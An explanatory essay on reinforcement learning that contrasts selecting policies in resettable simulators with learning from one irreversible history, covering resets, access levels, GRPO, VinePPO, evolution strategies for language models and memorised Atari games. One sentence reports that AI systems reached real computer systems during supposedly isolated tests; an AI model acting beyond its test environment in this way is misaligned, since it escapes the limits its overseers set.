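
The two losses add up to 1,000, so at least one is 500 or more. Tossing a coin makes both exactly 500, and any other rule does worse in one of the worlds. A better learning method doesn't help, because the first useful observation arrives after the only decision that matters. More time doesn't help either, because over a million steps the larger loss is at least 500,000, which is still half a point per step.

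If the agent could walk out again, this would be an easy bandit problem. It would lose at most one point before switching to the paying door, and its average loss per step would shrink towards zero. In the bandits that Bubeck and colleagues studied, a good solution to selection always gave a tolerable solution to control. This is not true when the doors lock. Theorists have found the same obstacle in much larger classes of problems. For example, Leike and Hutter (2015) noted in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no single policy can approach the best possible performance in every computable environment.

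With resets, the agent can find the better door in two trials. It opens the left door, receives one reward and resets, then does the same with the right door. A policy that then chooses the door with the higher reward loses no reward over the next 1,000 steps, whichever world it is in.

This works only if the trials take place in the same world as the final choice. An engineer who writes a simulator of the two doors has to put the reward behind one of them. If the engineer doesn't know which door has the reward in reality, the agent will learn only what the engineer programmed, and it will have a fifty per cent chance of choosing the wrong door in the real building. Rewinding the real building between trials would let the agent find out which door is right.

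### What has to be true for this to work

Turning control into selection depends on five conditions: the starting state can be restored, the trials have no lasting effects, the simulator matches the world, the score is complete when the episode ends, and the policy stays fixed during scoring.

If the robot's ankle wears down from run to run, policies tested later get lower scores, and the ranking depends partly on the order of the tests. A supply of identical new robots would work as well as a reset. The two doors are the extreme case, because without a reset only one trial is possible.

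Trials also have to leave everything outside the test unchanged. A simulated robot can fall 3,501 times without breaking anything, but some tests can have outside effects even when developers believe they are isolated. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that their systems had reached real computer systems during such tests.

The averages measure performance in the simulator, but the engineer wants performance in the world. If every policy's expected return in the simulator is within β of its real one, the chosen policy can fall short of the best by as much as 2ε + 2β. With ε = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the possible shortfall is 0.3, compared with 0.1 if β were 0. More runs reduce ε but leave β unchanged, and a search over many policies may favour those that benefit most from the simulator's errors.

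The score must also include everything that matters. If the engineer stops counting when the robot reaches the far wall, a gait that gets there quickly and burns out a motor a minute later will win. Demski gave the example of counting an animal's offspring, which would treat its lifetime as an episode. The count would leave out parenting and grandparenting, which help descendants survive but mean having fewer offspring. He thought an animal learning about its environment cannot divide its experience into unrelated episodes at all.

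In *Problem: safe AI from episodic RL*, Paul Christiano called it an "apparently optimistic assumption" that a learner maximizes its performance in each episode without considering how episodes affect one another. He judged a learner by comparing its total payoff with that of one fixed policy used in every episode of the same sequence. This comparison gives a policy no credit for making later episodes easier.

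Finally, if the weights change between the first run and the last, the average does not describe any single policy. A fixed policy can still respond to what happens. Kearns and colleagues defined a policy as any rule that turns the observed history into an action, so a robot may detect ice in its first few steps and shorten its stride. But the rule connecting ice with short strides has to stay the same across runs, and each reset has to erase the robot's memory of the ice.

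### Whether using a simulator is cheating

Reinforcement-learning researchers call a method model-free if it learns which actions to take without learning to predict how the environment will respond. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski pointed out that researchers often run such methods in a simulable environment. For his purposes, he wrote, "this is 100% cheating", because the method can learn only thanks to a good model of the environment. The learning program contains no model, but the engineer has supplied one, the simulator.

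Demski was asking how an agent could learn with as few assumptions as possible, and whether it could do so without models. He acknowledged that simulators make learning very fast and that most tasks can be divided into episodes reasonably well. But he objected that relying on simulators and episodes does not explain how an intelligent agent learns in the real world. Commenters pointed out that some model-free methods can run without either, so the objection does not apply to all of them, though Demski suspected that these methods still need to encounter the same situations repeatedly.

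Someone who has a good model is entitled to use it. A chess program can fairly play through possible continuations, since the rules are public and the task is to find good moves. Ng and Jordan wrote that they assumed a given model because they were interested in planning. Having the model does not make the task trivial. The equations of a tilting bicycle determine which policies will keep it upright, but nobody can find a good policy just by reading them, and finding one took a search.

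The confusion arises partly because the same algorithms serve both purposes. Marlos Machado explains in his lecture slides on reinforcement learning that planning uses simulated experience from a model and learning uses real experience from the environment, but many learning methods can run on either. Kearns and colleagues observed that their own results blurred the line between planning and learning, and that a simulator is more powerful than "a single continuous, irreversible trajectory" of experience. Sham Kakade's thesis, *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (2003), treats these two situations separately.

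John Langford noted in *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis* that any result that holds for a single history also holds with a simulator. The two-door example shows that the reverse is false. Demski's criticism is therefore fair against anyone who presents success in a simulator as evidence that an agent could have learned the same thing in one history, but it doesn't apply to an engineer who has a reliable simulator and wants a robot that walks.

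## Partial access to a simulator

Many learners have more than a single history but less than a perfect simulator. A technician can return a real robot to its starting position but not to the middle of a stumble. Learning theorists distinguish several levels of access to an environment and have proved that some problems need far more trials at one level than at the next.

### Five levels of access

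| Access | What the learner can do | The walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| One history | Act, with no way back | It walks down a hillside alone |
| Episodes | Start again from a starting state, which may be random | A technician stands it up at the starting line |
| Return to visited states | Also go back to any state it has already reached | A simulator saves the robot in mid-stumble and reloads it |
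| Sampling anywhere | Name any state and action and see a random next state and reward | An engineer types in a pose the robot has never reached |
| Known dynamics | Look up the probability of every next state | An engineer has the equations of motion and the chance of every slip |

Each level includes the abilities of the levels above it in the table. For example, someone who can sample anywhere can run an episode by beginning at the starting state and sampling one step at a time. With known dynamics, finding the best policy takes only computation. But Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024), in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, point out that listing every state is impractical in large problems. In those problems, a planner can use the known model as a simulator and apply methods designed for returning to visited states.

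Learning theorists usually call reinforcement learning in episodes "online", even though the environment resets after each one. In the version Mhammedi and colleagues describe, the learner runs a number of episodes, outputs a policy, and is judged only on that policy's shortfall. This is a selection problem by Demski's criteria. He used "online" for algorithms that must perform well throughout, so a theorem about online reinforcement learning may not apply to his robot, which has no resets.

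Software also tends to limit the learner to running episodes from the start. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) note in *VinePPO* that Gym, a standard toolkit for building environments, only allows resets to the initial state. The program that runs the environment could save and reload any state, but the usual interface does not let the learner do this.

### Observing an advantage instead of estimating it

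In *Pervasive Simulator Misuse with Reinforcement Learning*, Langford complained that many people with a resettable simulator choose methods that don't use resets. Some researchers want algorithms for the real world and use the simulator as a substitute. It makes sense for them to avoid resets, since a method that depends on resets would fail in the real world. Other people have a good simulator of the exact problem they want to solve and only need a good policy. Langford could not see why they would use the same methods.

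His argument concerns the advantage of an action, which is the expected return after taking it minus the expected return from that state under the current policy. Suppose a player wins half the time after making a certain move. The move was good if the player was far behind and every other move wins less often, but it may have been a blunder if the player was well ahead. A learner that cannot go back sees only what followed the move it made, so it has to estimate how the alternatives would have turned out, whereas a learner with a resettable simulator can return to the position and try them.

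Each simulated continuation, or rollout, is one random sample, but averaging more rollouts reduces the error, as it does when an engineer scores whole policies. A learned value function may misjudge some positions systematically, and more rollouts do not necessarily correct that.

Langford thought people might be put off by the extra simulation, and he argued that it is usually affordable. Suppose that the learner discounts rewards by a factor d per step. It can instead end each rollout with probability 1 − d after every step and add up the rewards without discounting. A reward t steps ahead then counts with probability dᵗ, so the expected total is the same. The average length of a rollout is

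1 / (1 − d),

which is 10 steps for d = 0.9, a value Langford said was common. With d = 0.99, it is 100 steps, or two seconds of the robot's walking. The argument is weaker for problems without discounting, where each rollout may have to run to the end of the episode.

A commenter who works on robotics replied that resets were a "half measure". Using them to find a policy assumes that solving the problem in the simulator is enough. If that is true, as in computer animation, an engineer can exploit the simulator much more thoroughly. Trajectory optimization, for example, adjusts a whole movement at once and can treat the laws of physics as soft constraints, which the movement may violate during the search. The commenter had found no convincing reason, at least in robotics, to allow resets but nothing more. Langford answered that resets work with every simulator, while methods that exploit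 a simulator more deeply are specific to one simulator or class of simulators. That is a good reason to develop general methods based on resets, but an engineer programming one particular robot may still do better with a specialized method.

Another commenter worked with simulators that needed so much computation that rollouts were impractical. The ability to query arbitrary states was still critical because it reduced the number of simulator calls. A further reply questioned whether the methods Langford criticized were designed for the real world, quoting an old remark by Sutton that "much of the field does not concern learning at all, but just planning".

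Demski objected to people presenting success in a simulator as an account of how an agent learns in the world. Langford had the reverse complaint, that people who had a simulator and a selection problem were using methods built for control.

### What episodes cannot teach

Langford was giving practical advice, but for some problems the ability to go back provably changes how many trials a learner needs. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that receives a class of deterministic policies, Π, and has to find one whose expected return is within ε of the best in the class. The learner knows nothing about the environment. It can always test the policies one at a time, but this takes about |Π|/ε² episodes, which is too many for a large class.

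They measure how hard a class is to learn by its spanning capacity, C(Π). In an environment where every action in every state has a fixed result, we can count the distinct state-action pairs that at least one policy in the class would reach at a given step. The spanning capacity is the maximum of this count over all steps and all such environments.

Suppose each policy takes action 1 in one particular state and action 0 everywhere else. With a million states, there are a million policies. In a fixed environment, always taking action 0 produces a single path, and each policy can leave that path only once. By step 20, the policies can therefore produce at most 21 different paths, one for each of the 20 places to leave the original path and one for staying on it. A class containing every possible policy could produce 2²⁰, or 1,048,576.

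Low capacity makes the trajectory trees of Kearns and colleagues much smaller, since a tree needs only the branches that some policy in the class would take. Jia and colleagues used this to show that the number of samples a learner needs is at most a constant times

(H · C(Π) / ε²) · ln(|Π|/δ),

where H is the length of an episode and δ is the permitted probability of failure. They also proved that no method can need fewer than a constant times (C(Π)/ε²) · ln(1/δ) for every environment. An environment can hide a reward behind any one of the C(Π) combinations, and each run tests only one combination at that step.

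The upper bound only requires that the learner can return to states it has visited, because a tree grows from states already reached. The lower bound holds even for a learner that can sample from any state. For this problem, sampling from unvisited states can therefore reduce the number of samples by at most a factor of about H · ln|Π|.

Low capacity does not guarantee that a class can be learned from a small number of episodes alone. For a range of whole numbers ℓ, Jia and colleagues proved that some class with capacity at most a constant times H^(4ℓ+2) takes at least on the order of 1/ε^ℓ episodes to learn, as long as this number is below 2^(H/3). With ℓ = 10, halving ε multiplies this minimum by 1,024, but it multiplies the upper bound for a learner that can go back by only a little more than 4. If ℓ grows with H, the gap becomes superpolynomial, which means that no polynomial in the capacity,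 the horizon and 1/ε bounds the number of episodes needed.

The proof uses combination locks, each of which requires H correct actions in a row. In a working lock, the full sequence earns a reward with probability 3/4, and any mistake lowers this to 1/2. Only a fraction ε of the locks work. In the others, the probability is 1/2 whatever the learner does. The learner cannot tell from the appearance of the states whether it has already made a mistake or whether the lock works.

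There are 2^(2H) locks, and each episode starts at one of them at random. A learner could work out a lock by trying it over and over, but random starts hardly ever give it the same lock twice. With H = 20, there are about 1.1 trillion locks, and a learner needs about 1.2 million episodes for an even chance of seeing some lock twice. A learner that can return to visited states can go back to a lock it has already seen and try it again.

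In this example, the reset after each episode leads to a new random lock. If the starting state and the effects of actions are fixed, the learner can return to any visited state by starting again and repeating the same actions. Jia and colleagues showed that when transitions are deterministic, learning from episodes achieves the same upper bound as sampling from any state. For example, a robot in a deterministic simulation can return to the middle of a stumble even if the software can only reset it to the starting line.

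The separation shows that episodes can be much weaker than returning to visited states, but it does not show that they usually are. Jia and colleagues proved that the difficult classes exist but did not construct one explicitly. They also identified a property that makes a low-capacity class learnable from episodes. A class has this property if there is a small core of policies, and each policy in the class has a few states of its own, such that every run of the policy either matches a run of some core policy or passes through one of those states. The learner can then collect most of its data with the core policies. All the low-capacity examples Jia and colleagues listed have this property, including the class in which each policy takes action 1 in one state.

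### Trying the same action twice

Mhammedi and colleagues studied letting a learner go back to states it has already visited, in problems where it has a set of candidate value functions instead of a class of policies. One candidate is correct, and the learner has to work out which to trust. It can check whether the value a candidate assigns to an action equals the expected reward plus the candidate's value for the best action in the next state.

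Randomness makes this difficult to check. Suppose a candidate assigns an action the value 0.5, there is no immediate reward, and the next state is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. The candidate is right, but each observed value differs from the prediction by 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25. If the next state were always worth 1, the candidate would be wrong, but the squared error would still be 0.25. A learner that sees each state only once can't distinguish these two cases directly.

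A learner that can return to an earlier state can take the same action there many times and average the results before comparing them with the prediction. After 100 repetitions, the expected squared error is 0.0025 in the random case and still 0.25 in the other case. A commenter on Langford's post named a two-repetition version of this trick as a favourite way to exploit a simulator.

SimGolf, the algorithm that Mhammedi and colleagues built on this idea, finds a policy within ε of the best after a number of samples that grows no faster than

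H⁵ · C² · ln(|Q|/δ) / ε⁴,

apart from logarithmic factors. Here |Q| is the number of candidates. C is the coverability of the environment, which is low if a single distribution of states and actions can give reasonable weight to everything that any policy is likely to encounter. Known methods for learning from episodes need much stronger assumptions about the candidates.

The result covers a problem that earlier methods could solve only in special cases. For example, the robot might see the corridor through a camera while people walk about in the background. The images vary endlessly, and the people's movements are correlated over time, but the robot's actions affect only a few underlying facts, such as where it is and whether it is upright. The number of samples SimGolf needs to learn this task does not depend on how many different images there are.

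The evidence for a gap is weaker here than in the combination-lock problem. Mhammedi and colleagues only conjecture that episodes alone are not enough under the same assumptions. SimGolf takes too much computation to be practical, and their more efficient algorithm, RVFS, requires stronger assumptions. As practical evidence, they cite Go-Explore, a program that returned to earlier states while learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. As of 2024, Go-Explore's score was far higher than those of the best agents trained from episodes alone.

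### Going back when part of the state is hidden

Returning to a state can mean two different things if the agent does not see all of it. In a card game, the simulator can save and reload its entire memory, so that the opponents hold the same cards in every retry. After a few retries, the agent will know that a certain bet wins against those cards, but in a real game it won't know what cards the opponents have. To find out how good the bet is, it should go back to the same visible situation and redraw the hidden cards in a way that fits the play so far.

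Jiang (2025), in *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States*, treats a correct reset as a draw from the belief state, which is the distribution of the hidden variables given everything observed so far. Drawing from it can be very hard. One exact method runs the simulator from the start until it happens to reproduce the observed history. If that history has 20 observations, each with two equally likely values, this takes about a million attempts on average.

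Engineers therefore use approximate samplers and have to choose between them. Jiang found that the best way to run a rollout depends on how they chose the sampler. If they chose it by comparing its sampled hidden variables with the true ones in simulated histories, they can draw the hidden variables once and let the simulator continue from there. If the sampler's average error is ε, the estimated return is then off by at most ε times the largest possible return.

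Engineers might instead compare only the next observation that each sampler predicts. A sampler can pass this test while getting a hidden variable wrong, because that variable may not affect the observations until later. A rollout that draws the hidden variables only once carries the mistake forward. Redrawing them at every step restores a guarantee when the rollout uses the same policy as the test data, but the possible error is multiplied by the number of steps left.

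Redrawing the hidden variable at every step can also make things worse. Jiang's example is a system in which an event occurs at random intervals and the hidden variable is the time until the next event. Suppose a bad sampler always predicts that the event is about to happen. If it draws only once, one event comes too early and the later intervals are correct, but if it redraws at every step, the event happens at every step.

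### Restarting an answer, or part of one

Training a language model to solve mathematics problems gives unusually good access to a simulator. The state is the prompt plus the answer so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. The result of every action is known exactly, and a program can return to any earlier state by feeding the model the same text again.

One widely used training method nevertheless needs only episodes. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards. In the form given in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the advantage of answer i is

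Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation),

where rᵢ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group.

Suppose the model gives eight answers and two are correct. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the group provides no signal.

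GRPO depends on attempting the same question eight times, which the learner facing random combination locks could not do. But GRPO restarts only from the beginning of the answer, so every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a wrong answer contains nine good steps and one fatal mistake, training discourages all ten steps equally.

VinePPO, the method of Kazemnejad and colleagues, also returns to points within the answer. After each step of reasoning, it feeds the partial answer back to the model, samples K continuations and records how many reach the correct result. If s is the partial answer before a step and s′ the one after it, the advantage of the step is

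A = V(s′) − V(s),

where V is the fraction of continuations that succeed. Kazemnejad and colleagues normally used K = 9. If three of nine continuations succeed before a step and eight of nine succeed after it, the step gets an advantage of 5/9, or about 0.56. If the next step leaves the rate at eight of nine, its advantage is zero.

The experiments come close to a direct test of Langford's argument. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared VinePPO with PPO, a standard method that is otherwise identical but trains a second neural network to estimate the values. They trained models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, and VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO and GRPO on both sets. Each round of VinePPO training took up to five times as long as a round of PPO with the smaller model and twice as long with the larger one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best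 accuracy about 3 times faster with the smaller model and 1.5 times faster with the larger.

Kazemnejad and colleagues also checked the larger model's value estimates against averages over 256 continuations. For most of training, PPO's value network did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. The rollouts identified the best step much more reliably. Both models are small by current standards, and the tasks were mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to other kinds of training.

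### Tools that act on the world

Language models increasingly work as agents that edit files, run programs and use online services. Feeding the earlier text back to the model no longer restores the state, because the files and services remain as the agent left them. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, adds that even for plain text, this does not exactly restore everything in the model's working memory. Zhang recommends repeating identical branches to measure how much their results vary.

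Records of past runs cannot always replace a reset. In an example based on one of Zhang's proofs, an agent presses button 1 on half of its runs and button 0 on the other half. It sees the same text every time and always succeeds. The server has a hidden setting, also 0 or 1, which does not appear in the records and which the agent's choice has always matched. If button 1 works under either setting and button 0 works only under setting 0, pressing button 1 instead of button 0 raises the average success rate from 50% to 100%. If button 0 works under either setting and button 1 works only under setting 1, the same change lowers the rate from 100% to 50%. The records are identical in both cases, so no analysis of them can determine which button is better. Restoring the server and pressing the other button would show which one is.

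Engineers have therefore started to build resets for everything an agent's tools can change. *Belayer* (2026) describes the state to restore as the model's text, the files and the running programs together. *DeltaBox* (2026) can roll an agent's isolated workspace back within milliseconds and start several copies from the same point, even in the middle of a task. *BunshinRL* (2026) stores the results of tool calls in a tree and records at each node only what the call changed. Runs that begin with the same calls can share these results, much as the trajectory trees of Kearns and colleagues reuse experience from states that several runs have in common.

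The speed of a reset affects how many alternatives an agent can try. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) gives the example of chip-design software. If going back means saving a file and relaunching the software, an agent either explores fewer designs or uses much more time and memory.

Some agents can also return to an earlier state after training, while doing their job. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives an agent a tool that restores an earlier state of its environment and conversation, while a separate memory keeps what the agent learned from the failed attempt. The agent has limited budgets of model calls and rollbacks, and only the final state and answer determine its score. Within those budgets, a mistake that the agent can undo does no more harm than a bad candidate in a search, so the agent is doing selection as it works.

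This works only for effects that a rollback can reverse. If an agent sends a customer the wrong invoice, restoring its files does not remove the invoice from the customer's inbox. *Belayer* restores only what is inside the agent's workspace and makes no guarantee for online services that the agent can change. *Planarian* (2026) extends snapshots to such services, even those without a function for saving their state, but a customer who has read the invoice will still know what it said after any snapshot is restored.

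Developers can avoid the problem during training by replacing outside services with simulated ones. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that controlled environments and recorded interactions reduce dependence on unreliable services. It adds that unrepresentative simulated responses can distort what the model learns. For example, if a simulated customer never objects to a second invoice, the agent may learn to send invoices before checking them.

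## Choosing fixed policies by score in practice

Researchers at OpenAI had already tried evolution in simulated environments on a large scale by the time Ofer suggested the idea to Demski. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to control simulated robots and play Atari games, using only the total score of each episode. Their method belongs to a family called evolution strategies, which dates from the 1960s.

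### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy starts from a single policy rather than a fixed list of policies. It tries many small random changes to that policy and moves it towards the changes that scored well.

Let θ be the list of all the weights in the policy's network. In each round, the program draws n lists of random numbers, ε₁, …, εₙ, with one number for every weight. The numbers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The program then runs an episode with each of the policies θ + σεᵢ, where σ sets the size of the changes, and records the return Fᵢ. The weights stay fixed throughout each episode. At the end of the round, the program updates the policy:

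θ ← θ + (α / nσ) · (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ),

where α sets the size of the step.

Suppose the policy has one weight, currently 1, and σ is 0.1. With ε = +1 and ε = −1, the program tests the weights 1.1 and 0.9, which earn returns of 5.2 and 4.8. The sum in brackets is 5.2 − 4.8 = 0.4, and dividing by nσ = 0.2 gives 2, an estimate of how fast the return rises as the weight increases. With α = 0.01, the weight becomes 1.02. Salimans and colleagues always tested changes in opposite pairs like this one. They also replaced the returns with their ranks, so that one extreme result could not dominate the update.

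A real network has many weights, and every test changes all of them at once, so a single return can't show which change helped. Over many tests, however, the changes that made no difference to the return tend to cancel out, while the helpful ones add up. The method thus assigns credit among the weights statistically, but it never assigns credit among the actions within an episode. If the robot falls at step 701, the formula still uses only the total return, so the program does not need to work out whether the mistake happened at step 700 or step 12.

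Policy-gradient methods, a common alternative, add randomness to the actions instead of the weights, so they must estimate which of the random actions in an episode affected the score. Salimans and colleagues showed that the variance of the simplest policy-gradient estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of steps, while the corresponding part of the variance in an evolution strategy does not depend on it. Discounting and value functions reduce the problem for policy gradients, but both can bias the estimate when actions have long-lasting effects. To test whether the number of steps affects an evolution strategy, the researchers used one to train a network on *Pong*, letting it choose an action every one, two, three or four frames. The network learned about equally fast each time, in around 100 updates.

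Because of the random changes, the method also maximizes the average return of the policies close to θ, which may differ from the return of θ itself. On the cliff grid, weights that lead the agent along the edge would have a low average return if slightly different weights led it off the cliff. An evolution strategy could therefore settle on the longer path, much as Sarsa did, even though the finished agent takes no random steps.

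The researchers valued the method mainly for its speed. Each processor can run its own episode and send the others a single number, the episode's return. If all the processors know which random seeds the others use, each can reconstruct every εᵢ and compute the same update. Training a simulated humanoid to walk in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, took about 11 hours on one machine with 18 cores and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores.

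The results were otherwise mixed. On six simpler MuJoCo tasks, Salimans and colleagues compared their evolution strategy with TRPO, a policy-gradient method trained for 5 million time steps. To match TRPO's performance, the evolution strategy needed 0.3 times as many steps on a swimming task, but 6.9 times as many on a hopping task and 7.9 times as many on a walking task. They also trained it on 51 Atari games, with about as much computation as was used for the published results of A3C, a method with a value function. The evolution strategy did better than A3C on 23 games and worse on 28.

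The evolution strategy scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which a player must take a long series of correct actions before scoring any points. An evolution strategy can improve only if some of the altered policies score better than others, so when they all score zero, it has no information about how to change the policy.

### Random search with linear policies

Evolution strategies had succeeded, but it was unclear how much of the method was necessary. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) replaced the neural network with a policy in which each motor command is a weighted sum of the robot's current measurements. Their program tests random changes to the weights in opposite pairs, then moves the weights toward the better change in each pair, in proportion to the difference between the two returns.

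They made three additions to this basic search. First, they divided each update by the standard deviation of the returns in that round. As the humanoid gets better at walking, small changes to its policy's weights can make it fall early, so the returns vary more and more. Without the division, the steps after 300 rounds would have been a thousand times larger than those at the start. Second, they rescaled the measurements so that one ranging from 90 to 100 would not have more influence than one ranging from −1 to 1. Third, they ignored the pairs in which neither policy did well.

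The search found linear policies for the humanoid with an average reward of more than 11,500, the highest that Mania and colleagues had seen reported. It took about 16 hours of processor time to reach the usual threshold of 6,000, compared with 240 hours for the evolution strategy. It did worse than PPO on a two-legged walking task, reaching a reward of 894 after a million time steps, compared with about 3,500 for PPO.

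Because the search was fast, Mania and colleagues could repeat each experiment with 100 random seeds, when fewer than ten was normal. The search succeeded about 70 per cent of the time on most tasks but only 20 per cent on the two-legged walker. On some seeds, the humanoid learned to hop on one leg, walk backwards or move in a swirling motion.

They also criticized how researchers measured efficiency. Papers typically reported how many episodes a method needed with its best settings, but didn't count the episodes spent finding those settings. Their own third addition reduced the number of episodes for the two-legged walker from 89,600 to 24,000, partly because it gave them one more setting to tune. An engineer with a simulator can run the uncounted episodes by using more computation, but a robot that gets only one run has no earlier runs in which to tune its settings.

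Mania and colleagues also tested random search on a problem from control theory: stabilizing a system of three quantities that slowly grow out of control if left alone. Random search succeeded, but it needed far more data than a standard engineering approach, which estimates the system's equations from data and then calculates the best controller for those estimates. They concluded that researchers should put more effort into methods that learn a model. Scoring whole policies requires few assumptions about the environment, but it ignores most of what happens in each episode.

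### Billions of weights

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested evolution strategies on large language models with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights, using only 30 altered models per round. For several years, most researchers had assumed that the method could not train such models, because a random change to billions of weights seemed unlikely to help. The main task was Countdown, a number puzzle in which a model might have to make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. One solution is 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

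The altered models always chose their most likely next token, so every difference in score came from the weights. The evolution strategy raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points across seven models, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. Qiu and colleagues tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each model but used the same evolution strategy settings for all seven.

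A replication by Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found a different ranking. It used the same evolution-strategy code but a different implementation of GRPO. Across four sets of problems and two small models, GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons.

Both studies tested Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown, and GRPO's results differed much more from one study to the other than the evolution strategy's did. With Llama, the evolution strategy reached 16.8 per cent in the first study and 15.2 per cent in the second, while GRPO reached 14.5 and 37.6 per cent. With Qwen, the evolution strategy reached 37.3 and 53.0 per cent, and GRPO reached 14.8 and 56.4 per cent. Abdi and colleagues suggested that the implementation of GRPO, the settings or the way of measuring accuracy might explain the disagreement. Whatever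 the reason, much of the evolution strategy's advantage in the first study depended on a weak result for GRPO.

Abdi and colleagues also found that training a model on Countdown with the evolution strategy made the model worse at HellaSwag, a test of common sense that it had done well on before. Its Countdown score stopped improving after about 200 rounds, but its HellaSwag score kept falling, eventually to about 10 per cent below its peak. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable.

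Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, worked out why this might happen. Most directions in which a model's weights can move have almost no effect on the score for a given task. In those directions, the returns give no guidance, so the evolution strategy wanders at random. If d is the number of weights, T the number of rounds and N the number of altered models per round, the distance it wanders is about

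α · √(dT / N).

Their model had about 4 billion weights, and they used α = 0.00075 and N = 30. With these values, the formula gives a distance of about 87 after 100 rounds and 173 after 400, and they measured 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO moved the weights by only 1.0 and 1.8 over the same series of tasks. Nearly all of the evolution strategy's movement was therefore random, yet in single-task training of 300 rounds, it beat GRPO on all four tasks they tried.

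The wandering had mixed effects on abilities that the score left out. After the model was trained on the four tasks in turn, its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent with the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3 per cent with GRPO. On an instruction-following test, the evolution strategy gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. Selection protects only what the score includes, which is the general problem Demski raised about counting an animal's offspring.

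Other researchers have greatly reduced the memory and computation the method needs. Much of a language model consists of matrices, and storing a separate random change for every entry takes a lot of memory. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, build each change from two much smaller matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the simplest version needs 8,192 random numbers instead of about 16.8 million. This made training with large populations about a hundred times faster for models with a billion weights. On 16 games and control tasks, their method did better than the ordinary evolution strategy on seven, about as well on seven and worse on two.

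With this method, Sarkar and colleagues could test more than a million altered models per round. A small language model they trained from scratch this way predicted text better than a model of similar size trained by ordinary gradient descent on the same amount of data per step. But the largest run needed about 180 times as many hours of computation. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated that the simplified changes add less than 0.1 per cent to the random variation in each update for matrices of this size. Their own variant tests each change once instead of in opposite pairs. Given the same training time, it did better in 11 of 14 settings and was never significantly worse.

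Researchers are still debating the use of evolution strategies for language models. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) reports that models of up to 32 billion weights are more likely to solve a problem in at least one of several attempts when trained with evolution strategies than with reinforcement learning. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) says it is unclear whether the method is practical, partly because of the evidence on forgetting.

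### Why the results do not rank methods for control

These experiments show that for many selection problems, a program can find good policies without determining why any particular episode went well. They do not show that it would do well if the results of its tests had real consequences, because none of the comparisons counts the humanoid's falls during training as a loss.

Even the ranking of the methods can depend on how hard it is to collect experience. Mania and colleagues compared published figures for the two-legged walking task, where the evolution strategy needed 37.9 million time steps to reach the same reward that TRPO reached in 4.8 million. With over a thousand processors, the evolution strategy can still finish first. But a single real robot taking fifty steps a second would need almost nine days with the evolution strategy and just over one day with TRPO. Both estimates hold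 only if somebody stands the robot up after every fall and the falls do no damage.

The forgetting that Abdi and colleagues observed is another example. An engineer training a model can save a copy after every round and keep only the best one, say from round 200. But Abdi and colleagues were interested in models that continue to learn after deployment. If such a model gets worse between rounds 200 and 500, its users receive the worse answers. Restoring the old weights would improve later answers but not those already given.

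### Memorized games

A search that selects for a high score can also succeed in ways the engineer did not intend. The Arcade Learning Environment, a standard collection of Atari games for testing learning programs, was originally deterministic, so the same sequence of actions from the start always led to the same result. A program could therefore do well by finding one good sequence and repeating it, without using any information from the screen.

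The Brute records the sequences of actions it has tried and their scores, then repeats the best one with occasional deviations. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) compared it with DQN, a well-known method that trains a neural network to play from screen images. In the game *Asterix*, the Brute averaged 6,909 points and DQN 3,501. DQN scored higher in *Beam Rider*, with 4,687 points to the Brute's 1,132. In an earlier comparison, which used a different protocol, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

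The creators of the collection then added randomness through "sticky actions", which make the game sometimes repeat the player's previous action instead of the new one. If this happens with probability 0.25 each time, a sequence with 20 changes of action has a chance of 0.75²⁰, or about 1 in 315, of running exactly as planned. After the first unplanned repeat, the game may be in a state that the Brute has never reached, where the rest of its sequence no longer works. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* reports that the Brute fails under these conditions. Programs that react to the screen can cope much better. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a set of tools for such experiments, found that sticky actions usually lowered the scores of DQN and a stronger method called Rainbow, but both still learned, and Rainbow remained ahead of DQN.

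The Brute solved the problem that the original games posed, because in a deterministic game the best sequence of actions is also the best policy. The researchers wanted programs that could play, and had assumed that a high score would require that ability. Sticky actions made this assumption more accurate by averaging each policy's score over many slightly different games.

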